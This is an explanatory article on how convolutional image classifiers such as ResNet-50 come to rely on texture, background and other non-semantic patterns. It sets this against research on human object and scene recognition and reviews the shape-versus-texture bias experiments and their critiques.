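# Why convolutional networks rely on non-semantic image patterns, and what this means for explaining them

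## What does a convolutional network compute, and when is a pattern non-semantic?

A convolutional network (CNN) is an image model that applies the same small learned filters at every position of a picture and combines their responses over several layers. CNNs are usually used for classification, which means assigning a photograph a label such as "zebra" or "boathouse". They were the standard tool for this for years and remain common, although newer designs, especially transformers, have replaced them in some uses.

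People usually justify a label by pointing to parts. In *HOLMES*, Dibitonto, Garcea and colleagues (2024) give the example of a cat, which a person would justify by the pointy ears in one place and the tail in another. Ears and tails are semantic patterns, meaning parts, properties or relations that people can name and would accept as a reason for the label. Training adjusts a CNN to produce the right labels without limiting it to semantic patterns, so it can use any pattern that correlates with the label in the data. Some of those patterns are non-semantic, meaning that people could not see or name them, or would not accept them as a reason for the label.

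### One image, from pixels to class scores

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network. ResNet-50 is a convenient example because many later experiments use it. Its input is a 224-by-224-pixel crop of an image, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total.

The first layer has 64 filters, each a small grid of weights 7 by 7 pixels across and three colours deep. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and sets negative sums to zero. In *Network In Network*, Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) write this response as max(w · x, 0), where w is the filter's weights and x is the patch. ResNet-50 also rescales the sums before setting negative ones to zero. The network then slides the filter across the image, two pixels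 at a time in this layer, and applies the same weights to each patch. This sliding is the convolution, and it produces a feature map, a grid of responses that shows where the filter matched and how strongly. For example, a filter with positive weights on its left half and equal negative weights on its right half responds strongly wherever brightness drops from left to right, and its response to a blank wall is zero.

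Sixty-four filters produce 64 maps of 112 by 112 responses. Pooling shrinks each map to 56 by 56 by keeping only the largest response in the 3-by-3 neighbourhood around every second position in each direction. Later layers apply their filters to these maps instead of to pixels, so later filters respond to combinations of earlier responses. The maps become smaller and more numerous from layer to layer, until the last layer of filters produces 2,048 maps of 7 by 7. On the usual account, which Dibitonto and colleagues repeat, early filters detect edges and stripes and late ones detect complex shapes, but it takes experiments to establish whether the late filters depend on shape.

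The network then averages each of the 2,048 maps over its 49 positions, a step called global average pooling. Each of the 1,000 possible classes has its own weight for each average, and the weighted sum is that class's score. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The network predicts the class with the largest number.

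The weights start out random. For every training image the network produces its 1,000 numbers, and the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the number for the correct class. The training procedure then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. He and colleagues repeated this for up to 600,000 batches of 256 images, or roughly 120 passes through the training set. The loss has no term for where the object is, which parts it has or which pixels mattered.

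### ImageNet and "sub-symbolic" knowledge

The training images came from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full database held 14,197,122 images in August 2014, under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns from the general to the specific. Most papers that mention ImageNet mean the smaller set from its yearly competition, which has 1,000 classes. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) lists 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing in this set. The choice of classes is lopsided, with 118 dog breeds but only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

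In the classification task, each photograph has one label and no location. In 2011 the organisers added a second task, in which an algorithm must also draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned the object's appearance or only its surroundings. Taking the best competition result for each class, Russakovsky and colleagues found that very large things, such as boathouses, mosques and steel arch bridges, were named with 96.4% accuracy and located with 73.4%. For large things, such as killer whales and lions, the figures were 97.0% and 82.4%. They conclude that very large objects tend to have distinctive backgrounds, which help with the label but not with the box. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since a toyshop, another of their very large objects, is also hard to draw a box around.

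WordNet represents knowledge symbolically, with explicit, human-readable entries for concepts and links between them. An ordinary CNN gets none of this during training. Each label is just a position in a list of 1,000, and the loss treats "zebra" as no closer to "lion" than to "teapot". Dibitonto and colleagues call the CNN's knowledge "fully sub-symbolic", meaning that it consists of numerical weights and activations, with no explicit symbols for things, parts or relations. To explain a label by its parts, they had to get the list of parts from an outside knowledge base. Builders of concept-based models face the same problem. To solve it, *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* describes looking up each ImageNet class in WordNet and attaching broad concepts such as plant, tool and vehicle to its images.

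The term describes how a network stores what it has learned, and it applies whether or not any filter or group of filters responds to ears.

### What an average throws away

Suppose an image consists of four patches in a two-by-two grid, and a filter's responses to them are 3 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. The average response is (3 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1. If we rearrange the patches so that the top row gives 0 and 1 and the bottom row 0 and 3, the average is still 1, as it is for all 24 orders of the patches. A classifier that uses only the average therefore gives all these images the same score. Adding more filters does not help, because shuffling the patches leaves each filter's average unchanged. The average also does not show how the responses are spread, since four weak responses of 1 give the same average as one strong response of 4 and three of 0.

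Lin and colleagues, who proposed global average pooling, note that it "sums out the spatial information" and consider this an advantage, because an object should get the same label wherever it appears in the image.

It would be easy to conclude that ResNet-50, which ends in just such an average, ignores arrangement. The conclusion does not follow. The example assumes that each response depends on one patch alone, and in a deep network this is false. The receptive field of a unit is the area of the image that can affect its response, and it grows with every layer. For a plain stack of layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width as

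r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁),

where kₗ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer l, and each s is the step by which an earlier layer moves. ResNet-50's opening filter (width 7, step 2) and the pooling after it (width 3) give 1 + 6 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels. By the last layer the width is 483 pixels, more than twice that of the input. Neighbouring units there sit 32 pixels apart, so their receptive fields overlap almost entirely. If someone shuffled the patches of a real photograph, the responses themselves could change before the network averaged anything. A late filter could respond to an eye above a mouth, and the average would preserve the fact that it had.

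The formula gives the pixels that could affect a unit, but not how much each one does. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much a unit's output changes when a given pixel changes slightly. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field had by far the most influence, which fell towards the edges roughly like a bell curve. For a simplified network, they calculated that the full field grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the influential part grows only with the square root of that number. In a ResNet that they trained to label street scenes, the full field was 505 pixels wide, while the influential part was about 100 pixels wide before training and close to 150 after it.

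A large receptive field lets a network use the arrangement of parts, but doesn't show that it does. Researchers have to test that by shuffling parts of images or by comparing the network with others whose design prevents them from using arrangement.

### Three things that go by the name "non-semantic"

A network that labels cows correctly might depend on the grass behind them, or on the coat, which is part of the cow but would look much the same on a rug. It might also depend on something people cannot see, such as a very faint variation in pixel values, or on something visible that nobody has a word for. All of these patterns count as non-semantic, but they require different tests. Moving the cow to a beach removes the grass but leaves the coat. An explanation that highlights the cow's body rules out the grass, but it does not show whether the coat or the animal's shape mattered, because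 both occupy the same pixels.

Patterns without a name are the hardest to identify. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) showed people the image regions to which each filter of AlexNet, an earlier CNN, responded most strongly, and asked what the regions had in common, if anything. For each object class, an average of 7% of the filters matched a semantic part, such as a horse's hoof. About 10% more matched something else that people could describe, such as a colour or a fragment of a part. Most matched nothing that people could describe. Many filters contribute little to any given class, however, so these figures do not show that AlexNet relied mainly on nameless patterns. Of the roughly nine filters that contributed most to identifying a class, 40% matched a part. A concept may also be spread over several filters, none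 of which would look meaningful alone.

For some classes, texture (a repeating surface pattern) is a proper reason for a label, though the example of the coat may suggest otherwise. When the organisers of the ImageNet competition had people rate the classes for texture, a punching bag was rated as having none, a horse a little and a honeycomb a lot. A honeycomb more or less consists of its repeating cells. Hoak and McDaniel (2024), in *Explorations in Texture Learning*, ran ResNet-50 on 5,640 texture pictures in 47 categories. The network gave the label "honeycomb" to 73.1% of the pictures in the "honeycombed" category. Some of them show bees' honeycomb, and a person would also cite the hexagonal cells as the reason for that label. Others show bathroom tiles, which a person would not call honeycomb, so even for this class texture is a good reason but not a sufficient one.

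Stripes are harder to classify as semantic or non-semantic. In the same experiment, the network labelled 38.1% of the striped pictures "zebra" and 16.9% "tiger". Most people would mention stripes to explain why an animal is a zebra and not a horse, but they would not call a striped sofa a zebra. Stripes are semantic when they distinguish one horse-like animal from another, and non-semantic when they alone determine the label and no animal is present. Whether a pattern is semantic therefore depends on its role, so a list of acceptable textures would not settle the matter. The network also had to pick one of 1,000 labels, and "just stripes" was not among them. The result shows that stripes can be enough to produce the answer "zebra", but not how much they count in a photograph of an actual zebra.

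About a quarter of the dotted pictures were classified as "bib", and Hoak and McDaniel easily found bibs with polka dots when they looked through some of the training images. The dots are visible, nameable and on the object, but nobody would call something a bib because it has dots. To be semantic, a pattern must therefore have a name and also be something people accept as a reason for the label. This is stricter than the definition used by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, for whom a semantic part is a region that people can interpret. Unlike dots, scales would be a fair reason to say "fish" or "snake", but the most common label for scaly pictures was "honeycomb", at 13.5%, and the experiment found no link between scales and any fish or reptile.

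The boundary between semantic and non-semantic patterns is no clearer for backgrounds. Water is not part of a boathouse, but a person might mention the lake when explaining the label, since a shed in a field is probably not a boathouse. People also use context to recognize small objects. Russakovsky and colleagues point out that a person can infer a quill from a few barely visible feathers near a hand. Grass behind a cow is also evidence for the label, though weaker, but it does not count as a reason for the label because the animal would still be a cow on a beach.

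Whether someone can name a pattern depends on their expertise. Russakovsky and colleagues compared a trained human labeller with GoogLeNet, the CNN that won the 2014 competition, on 1,500 test images. Fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, accounted for 37% of the labeller's errors and 7% of the network's. A dog breeder may have been able to name some of the patterns the network used that the labeller could not, such as the position of an ear or the wave in a coat. It is therefore fairer to call a pattern semantic if someone who knows the class well would accept it once it was pointed out. Variations too faint for anyone to see are non-semantic by this standard.

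## Do people recognise objects and scenes by their parts?

People can usually name the parts that justify a label, but they may not have recognised the object by those parts. *Recognition-by-Components*, by the psychologist Biederman (1987), gives the best-known account of how people could recognise objects by their parts. It proposes that people break the image of an object into simple volumes, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones, and recognise the object from these volumes and how they fit together. Biederman called the volumes geons and thought that about 36 kinds would be enough, much as about 44 basic speech sounds are enough for all English words.

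### Simple volumes and their relations

On this account, the visual system first extracts the edges in the image, producing something like a line drawing. It splits the drawing where the outline turns sharply inwards, as it does where a cup's handle meets the side. It then identifies each piece by whether its edges are straight or curved, whether they are parallel, symmetrical or aligned, and whether they end at the same point. These properties change little with the viewpoint, and judging them requires no exact measurement. Finally, the visual system compares the arrangement of pieces with arrangements in memory. A partial match can be enough, so a chair with a missing leg is still recognisable.

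The relations between geons matter as much as the geons themselves. A curved handle on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same handle across the top makes a pail. Biederman calculated how many objects geons and their relations could distinguish. Two geons can vary in relative size (3 options), in whether one is above, below or beside the other (2.4 options on average, because he judged that about a fifth of objects have no fixed top and bottom), and in three details of how they join (2 options each). This gives 3 × 2.4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 57.6 possible relations. With 36 × 36 pairs of geons, there are about 74,650 possible two-geon objects, and adding a third geon raises the number to 154 million. Biederman generously estimated that a person knows 30,000 objects. If these are spread fairly evenly over the possible combinations, two or three geons will nearly always identify an object.

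The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that objects are spread evenly across the possible arrangements of volumes. Dogs, horses and cows have similar volumes in similar arrangements, and differ mostly in proportions and detail. The theory is also meant to explain only the first, broad identification of an isolated object, usually at the level of "dog" or "lamp", and not how people tell one breed of dog from another.

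### Removing parts and removing lines

Biederman and his colleagues tested the theory by showing people incomplete drawings. In one experiment, 48 people saw line drawings of 36 common objects and named each one as fast as they could. Each drawing appeared for a tenth of a second, followed by a jumble of lines that cut off further processing. Some drawings showed only a few of the object's parts, so an aeroplane that needed nine parts to look complete might appear as only a fuselage and two wings. When people saw three or four parts of a six- or nine-part object, they named it correctly almost 90% of the time. They also named complete objects with many parts at least as fast as simple ones, which would be surprising if they had to trace the outline bit by bit.

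A second experiment tested whether people need to find an object's parts to recognise it. The experimenters made two versions of drawings of 35 objects, removing the same amount of line from each. In the recoverable versions, the gaps fell in the middle of lines, where people could fill them in by continuing a straight line or smooth curve. In the nonrecoverable versions, the gaps fell where parts meet, and the remaining lines seemed to run from one part into the next. For example, the curve of a cup's handle continued into the rim.

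People named the recoverable drawings accurately if they had enough time, but got 65% wrong when they saw them for only a tenth of a second. For the nonrecoverable drawings, the median error rate was 100%. Even people who had seen the intact drawings beforehand and had five seconds to look at each nonrecoverable version got more than 60% wrong.

The nonrecoverable drawings had also lost many of their corners, which might have been why people could not recognise them. To check this, the experimenters removed between 25% and 65% of the lines from drawings of 18 objects, either at corners or in mid-line, without letting the remaining lines join up misleadingly. Removing corners caused more errors when people had little time to look. With 65% of the lines gone and a tenth of a second to look, the error rate was 54% for missing corners and 31% for gaps in mid-line. But with three quarters of a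 second, it was below 10% in both cases. Missing corners therefore cannot explain why the nonrecoverable drawings stayed unrecognisable for five seconds.

These experiments are interventions, so they are much better evidence than asking people what they noticed. They show that lines which suggest the wrong parts can make an object unrecognisable, but not that people store objects as cylinders and cones. Biederman himself says that none of the experiments tested his particular set of geons. A theory with a different list of parts, or one in which people match larger pieces of contour, could explain much of the same data. *Recognition-by-Components* describes stages of processing, but *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023) concedes that models from psychology cannot identify objects in natural photographs, a task CNNs do well.

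Line drawings contain almost no texture or colour, so people in these experiments had to rely mostly on contours. Biederman and a colleague therefore compared drawings with full-colour photographs. People named the photographs 11 milliseconds faster on average, but their error rate was 3.9% higher. Photographs did not help more with objects that have a typical colour, such as bananas, than with objects that can be any colour, such as chairs. Surface detail is evidently unnecessary for naming clearly visible, isolated objects. People might still use it when it is available, because a second cue need not speed up naming if the first is sufficient.

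Biederman made an explicit exception for surfaces such as water, sand and snow, which he supposed people identify mainly by texture and colour because they have no fixed shape. To recognise a hairbrush or a keyboard, people probably need both a few large volumes and a region of bristles or keys, which they take in as a texture instead of one by one.

### Children's names for new objects

Shape also guides how children learn words. In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning* (1988), Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds an unfamiliar object, called it "a dax", and asked about other objects that differed from it in shape, size or texture. The children tended to extend the name to objects of the same shape, even when their size or texture was very different. Adults did so more consistently. The preference was weaker when the children matched objects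 without hearing a name.

Psychologists call this a shape bias. It is good evidence that people use shape to name objects, but only indirect evidence about how they recognise a familiar object at a glance, because the children were deciding what a word covers and had plenty of time to look. It also does not show that the children divided the shape into parts.

### Scenes and context

People seem to recognise a kitchen before they pick out objects in it, such as the kettle. In *Modeling the Shape of the Scene* (2001), Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba described scenes by overall properties such as openness, naturalness and roughness. A computer can estimate these properties without identifying any objects, by measuring how strongly brightness varies at different orientations and scales in a few coarse regions of the image. Scenes with similar values often belong to the same category, such as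 coasts, forests or streets.

This proves that coarse statistics carry enough information to sort many scenes, but a computer model cannot prove that people sort them that way. *Analysis and Synthesis of Natural Texture Perception From Visual Evoked Potentials* cites a growing number of studies in which such statistics play a key role in people's rapid perception of scenes, objects and materials. In this respect, people do something like averaging over the image, but the result is a first impression they can check by looking around.

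The scene then affects how well people recognise the objects in it. Stephen Palmer (1975) showed people a scene, such as a kitchen, and then briefly flashed a drawing of a single object. They identified an object that belonged in the scene, such as a loaf of bread, more accurately than one shown without a scene first. They did worst with objects that did not belong, such as a mailbox. Some of this advantage may come from guessing, because someone who has just seen a kitchen might say "bread" after making out only a vague oblong. Whether people see the object better or guess it matters less in everyday recognition, because a good guess is usually right. Biederman gives the example of someone identifying a shirt in a pile of laundry from a bit of fabric. He treats this as inference from a short list of possibilities and excludes it from his theory, along with all other uses of context.

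People, like CNNs, can use a background as evidence of what an object is. But given a little time, a person who sees a mailbox in a kitchen will still call it a mailbox. The important comparison with networks is how far the background can override the object.

### A texture-like code in the visual cortex

If people recognise objects by their parts and the relations between them, some area of the brain should respond differently when those relations are wrong. The obvious candidates are the category-selective regions of the visual cortex, which respond more strongly to some kinds of thing, such as faces, than to others.

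To test this, researchers make scrambled images that contain the same visual features as a photograph in different places. A common method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until certain statistics match those of the photograph. The statistics often come from a CNN. For every pair of filters i and j in a layer, the method computes

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) × Fⱼ(p),

where Fᵢ(p) is the response of filter i at position p. Suppose one filter gives 3, 0, 1 and 0 at four positions and another gives 2, 0, 0 and 5. The sum is 3 × 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 6, and it stays 6 if all four positions trade places. It records that two features occurred together, but not where. Because filters in later layers cover larger areas, whole fragments such as an eye can survive the scrambling.

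*Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (Jagadeesh and Gardner, 2022) found that people easily picked out the natural image of an object among scrambled versions with matched features. Activity in category-selective regions of their visual cortex did not separate the natural image from the scrambled ones, although it did separate images of different categories. CNNs trained on ImageNet were similarly insensitive to how the features were arranged.

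This counts against only half of Biederman's theory. The activity did not reflect how parts were arranged, but the regions may well respond to something like parts, since the scrambled images keep many features and fragments. People obviously notice the arrangement, so the information must be somewhere in the brain. In his dissertation, *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* (2022), Jagadeesh suggests that the visual cortex supplies a rich set of basic features, which attention and the task then select and combine. A brain scanner also averages over many neurons, so it can miss differences that individual neurons register.

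Recordings from neurons in macaques partly answer that worry. In *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex*, experimenters showed monkeys unfamiliar objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently, and recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. Both shape and texture could be read from the responses, but texture more accurately. The experimenters then used the responses to choose which of two objects matched a sample, one with the same shape and the other with the same texture. The neural responses favoured the texture match about as strongly as the networks did. The paper concludes that the preference for shape in perception must depend on further processing, perhaps after this stage.

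Results from other neurons make it hard to argue that the visual cortex codes only texture. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* used the responses of neurons to steer two image generators, one of which tended to produce textures and the other object-like pictures. From earlier to later visual areas, the balance shifted gradually towards the object-like generator. The two generators also differ in design and training, so objects may not account for all of the shift.

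### Do brains and networks share this code?

The activations of CNNs predict brain responses to pictures fairly well, and many researchers have taken this as a sign that CNNs and brains recognise objects in similar ways. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, looked for another explanation. They recorded brain waves from 57 people who viewed 200 photographs, each in its original form, as a scrambled texture, and with the background removed. They measured how different the brain's responses were for each pair of images, and tried to predict these differences from the activations of five networks.

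When people looked at the original photographs, the networks' activations for those photographs predicted the brain responses only marginally better than their activations for the scrambled textures did. The predictions were best when people looked at textures. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) argues for the same explanation, starting from the fact that networks that recognise objects more accurately do not reliably predict neural responses better. If networks matched brains because both recognise objects in the same way, we would expect accuracy and prediction to improve together.

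Loke and colleagues describe their textures as free of semantic information, which may be too strong. In *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization*, people could tell some categories apart better than chance from simple texture images alone. They did best with coarse categories, natural objects and colour images. People can therefore use texture as a cue, and some of the brain activity it predicts may be useful for recognition. Brain waves are also an imprecise measure. The 22 electrodes in this analysis were on the back of the head, and the participants only had to watch.

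The two systems can share a sensitivity to texture and still work differently. *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente* (Exame, 2026) reports a study in which Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar recorded from 288 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. In the usual test, which predicts neural responses from networks' features, the networks did reasonably well. When the researchers reversed the test, the neural responses left many of the networks' features unexplained, although each monkey's responses could predict the other's. The networks therefore seem to contain features with no counterpart in the recorded neurons. The features that did match the neurons better predicted how people and monkeys performed.

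Behavioural evidence suggests the same. Deutschlandfunk reported in *Studie* (2026) that people readily name an animal from its outline even when small crosses fill the inside. A code that discards the overall arrangement could not support this.

### What makes two things seem alike

People and CNNs can also be compared by their similarity judgements, without brain recordings. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues used 4.7 million human judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out, with pictures covering 1,854 kinds of object. They derived the same judgements from VGG-16, a CNN trained on ImageNet, using its activations just before the class scores. For each pair of images, they multiplied the two lists of activations entry by entry and added up the products. The pair with the largest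 sum counted as most alike, and the third image was the odd one out.

They then looked for a small number of dimensions that would reproduce the choices. Every object received a score of zero or more on each dimension, and objects with high scores on the same dimensions tended to be grouped together. People's choices required 68 dimensions and the network's required 70. Two experts looked at the highest-scoring images for each dimension and judged whether the dimension was mainly semantic, such as "food-related", mainly visual, such as "green" or "stringy", or a mixture.

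Semantic dimensions dominated in people. VGG-16 had a larger share of visual or mixed dimensions than people did, and four other networks gave similar results. Because there were only two raters, the researchers also checked the pattern with a computer model of word meanings and found the same result.

Mahner and colleagues use "semantic" in a narrower sense than it has in "semantic pattern". They count roundness as visual, although it is a good reason to call something a ball. Their "visual" dimensions include shape as well as texture. Some of the network's dimensions corresponded to round, box-like or tube-like shapes, so the network had learned something about shape.

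The larger difficulty is that people give their answers after recognising the objects. Someone who groups a banana with a loaf of bread has already recognised both and is using the knowledge that people eat them. The result shows what people consider important about objects, but not whether they recognised the banana by its curve, its colour or both. VGG-16 had no experience of eating and was trained only to give the correct label. Training can change which things a network treats as similar. The Decoder's *Human-aligned AI models prove more robust and reliable* describes networks that researchers adjusted to imitate human similarity judgements. The adjusted networks placed lizards closer to other animals and further from plants of the same colour.

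### Recognising and giving reasons

Biederman begins his case with a drawing of a nonsense object. People cannot say what it is, but they agree almost unanimously on where its parts begin and end, and describe them as blocks, cylinders and funnels. He suggests that these descriptions may reflect the system by which people identify objects. That is possible, but the example also shows that people can describe an object's parts without recognising it, so listing the parts of a familiar object does not prove that people used them to recognise it.

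Timing is another reason for doubt. In the experiments with briefly shown drawings, people saw the object for a tenth of a second and named it within about a second. An explanation such as "it has pointy ears and a tail" takes longer, and the person giving it can look at the picture again or recall what cats have. The explanation would be the same whether they had recognised the cat by its ears, its fur or the sofa.

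People's reasons can be wrong even when they are sincere. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and when asked, almost all denied that position had played a role. Recognising a cat may be different from choosing a product, but nothing guarantees that people have better access to how their own vision works.

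A pattern therefore counts as semantic if people accept it as a reason for the label, whether or not it caused their own recognition. Someone who recognises a zebra by its stripes alone can still justify the label by pointing to its hooves, mane and horse-like build, and can withdraw the label if the animal turns out to lack them. To learn whether the hooves contributed to recognition at first glance, an experimenter would have to hide them and see whether recognition became slower or less accurate.

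## Do convolutional networks go by texture or by shape?

CNNs could label photographs scrambled into texture, but they were bad at labelling sketches, which have contours but no texture. These results did not fit many researchers' assumption that CNNs recognise objects by shape, which was based on the usual claim that late filters detect complex shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) therefore tested CNNs on images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. They concluded that CNNs go mainly by texture and people by shape. Researchers have since disputed how to test this and what counts as texture.

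### The cue-conflict test

In a cue-conflict test, each image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, and the network's answer shows which cue it relied on. Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They also used 48 texture pictures, three per category. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, while those for man-made objects were often pictures filled with many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks in the study labelled correctly.

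They then combined the pictures by style transfer, which changes an image's pixels step by step until a CNN's responses to it meet two targets. For a cat with elephant skin, the responses at each position should resemble those to the cat photograph, which preserves the cat's contours. The responses should also match those to the elephant skin in the same position-free statistics that researchers used to scramble photographs for the brain studies. The result looks roughly like a cat made of wrinkled grey skin. The researchers made images from 1,280 of the 7,680 possible pairs of object and texture, or 80 per category.

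People saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing. They then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said there was no right or wrong answer. In total, 97 people took part in nine experiments, including the cue-conflict experiment. The researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet labels to the same 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

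The score is the shape bias,

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape class and N_texture the number that match the texture class. Answers that match neither do not count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. When ResNet-50 processed the cat with elephant skin, it gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three labels.

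Simpler tests also suggested that the networks rely little on shape. When Geirhos and colleagues filled the objects with black or reduced them to edges, the networks' accuracy fell far below people's. But a network trained on photographs has never processed an edge drawing, so it may fail because the image is unfamiliar rather than because it ignores shape. The researchers used style transfer to keep the images closer to photographs, but this only partly avoided the problem. They acknowledge in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

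### Three objections

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the way the test was built.

They argue first that style transfer carries over colours and pieces of contour as well as texture, so an image with the "texture" of a chair can contain recognisable bits of chair. The original study partly allows for this. It defines texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and notes that many bottles side by side meet this definition even though each bottle has a shape. If a network answers "bottle" because of the bottle necks, the test still records a preference for texture.

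Their second objection is that the texture covers the whole image, including the background, while the shape appears only once. Because a CNN adds up evidence from all positions, the texture class has an advantage it would not have in a photograph of a real object.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, had already tested this. They covered the background of the cue-conflict images with white at six levels of opacity, from fully transparent to fully opaque. They also replaced labelling with a comparison of three images: an anchor, one with the same shape as the anchor, and one with the same texture. This is similar to the experiments in which children hear that an object is "a dax". They recorded the network's activations just before the class scores for all three images, then compared the shape match and the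 texture match and counted how often each one's activations were more similar to the anchor's.

With the original backgrounds, ResNet-50's activations favoured the shape match in only 2% of trials. With a white background, they favoured the shape match slightly more often than the texture match. The original labelling procedure gave a very similar pattern, so the new comparison does not explain the change.

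An untrained ResNet-50, with random weights, also favoured the shape match. The two matching shapes were identical outlines in the same place, so the network could have matched them by pixel overlap alone. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions, and the networks still favoured shape. The preference was weaker with unfamiliar shapes and textures, which come closest to the tests with children. The experiments show that the background accounted for much of the measured texture bias. But even without it, the standard ResNet-50 fell far short of people's strong preference for shape.

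The third objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of the categories, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. This could have raised their score somewhat, but the icons alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 22% and 96%.

### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also object, more fundamentally, that when cues conflict, one can determine the network's prediction because it is conspicuous, even if the network hardly needs it in an ordinary photograph. They propose cue suppression instead, which weakens one cue in an ordinary image and measures the loss of accuracy.

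They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into square tiles and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid was supposed to disrupt global shape, meaning the outline of the whole object and the arrangement of its parts. A 6 by 6 grid was supposed to disrupt local shape, meaning the contours within a small region, such as the edge of an ear.

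Burgert and colleagues had twenty people and a range of networks label 800 photographs from 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, for a fifth of a second, and chose its category from a list of words instead of icons. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that people and networks kept under each change to the photographs.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
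|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when fine texture was removed but lost most of it under the 6 by 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

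In the same table, people lost about 2% of their accuracy when the texture was smoothed, while the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20%. By this test too, the network depends on texture far more than people do. It also depends more on colour and on both scales of shape, so its accuracy generally falls more than people's when any cue is missing.

Comparing the columns with each other is harder because the changes are not equally strong. By the researchers' measures on 800 ImageNet photographs, a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the fine texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle because the shuffle is the stronger change. The researchers acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without eliminating it, and that smoothed images can still contain visible texture.

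The choice of photographs matters as well. Most of the 800 were those that a ResNet-50 had labelled with the greatest confidence, and networks had to choose among only 16 broad categories. When the researchers repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with smoothed texture and 24% under the fine shuffle. Texture mattered more in this test, perhaps because fur and feathers help to separate similar breeds and species, or because the photographs were harder. The shuffle still did more harm than the smoothing in 88% of classes. Classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, spider's web, stone wall and zebra. The zebra result fits Hoak and McDaniel's finding that stripes alone can be enough for the label "zebra".

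### Does a fine shuffle isolate local shape?

Cutting a 224-pixel image into a 6 by 6 grid gives tiles about 37 pixels wide, while a 3 by 3 grid gives tiles about 75 pixels wide. Shuffling the tiles preserves any contour that lies within a single tile. A cat's ear 30 pixels wide stays intact if it lies within one tile, but the finer grid always cuts an ear 60 pixels wide. Both shuffles also destroy the global shape, the finer one more thoroughly. The fall from 83% to 28% therefore results from damage both to medium-sized parts and to the relations between neighbouring parts.

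Shuffling can also break up coarse textures, such as a giraffe's patches or the squares of a large chessboard, when the pattern extends over several tiles. Burgert and colleagues report that the shuffle preserves texture perfectly, with a score of 1.000, but their score could hardly have detected this damage. It combines the contrast within windows 11 pixels wide with the share of fine detail in the whole image, each capped at 1. Coarse patterns hardly affect the score, and the cap hides any extra detail that the cuts add.

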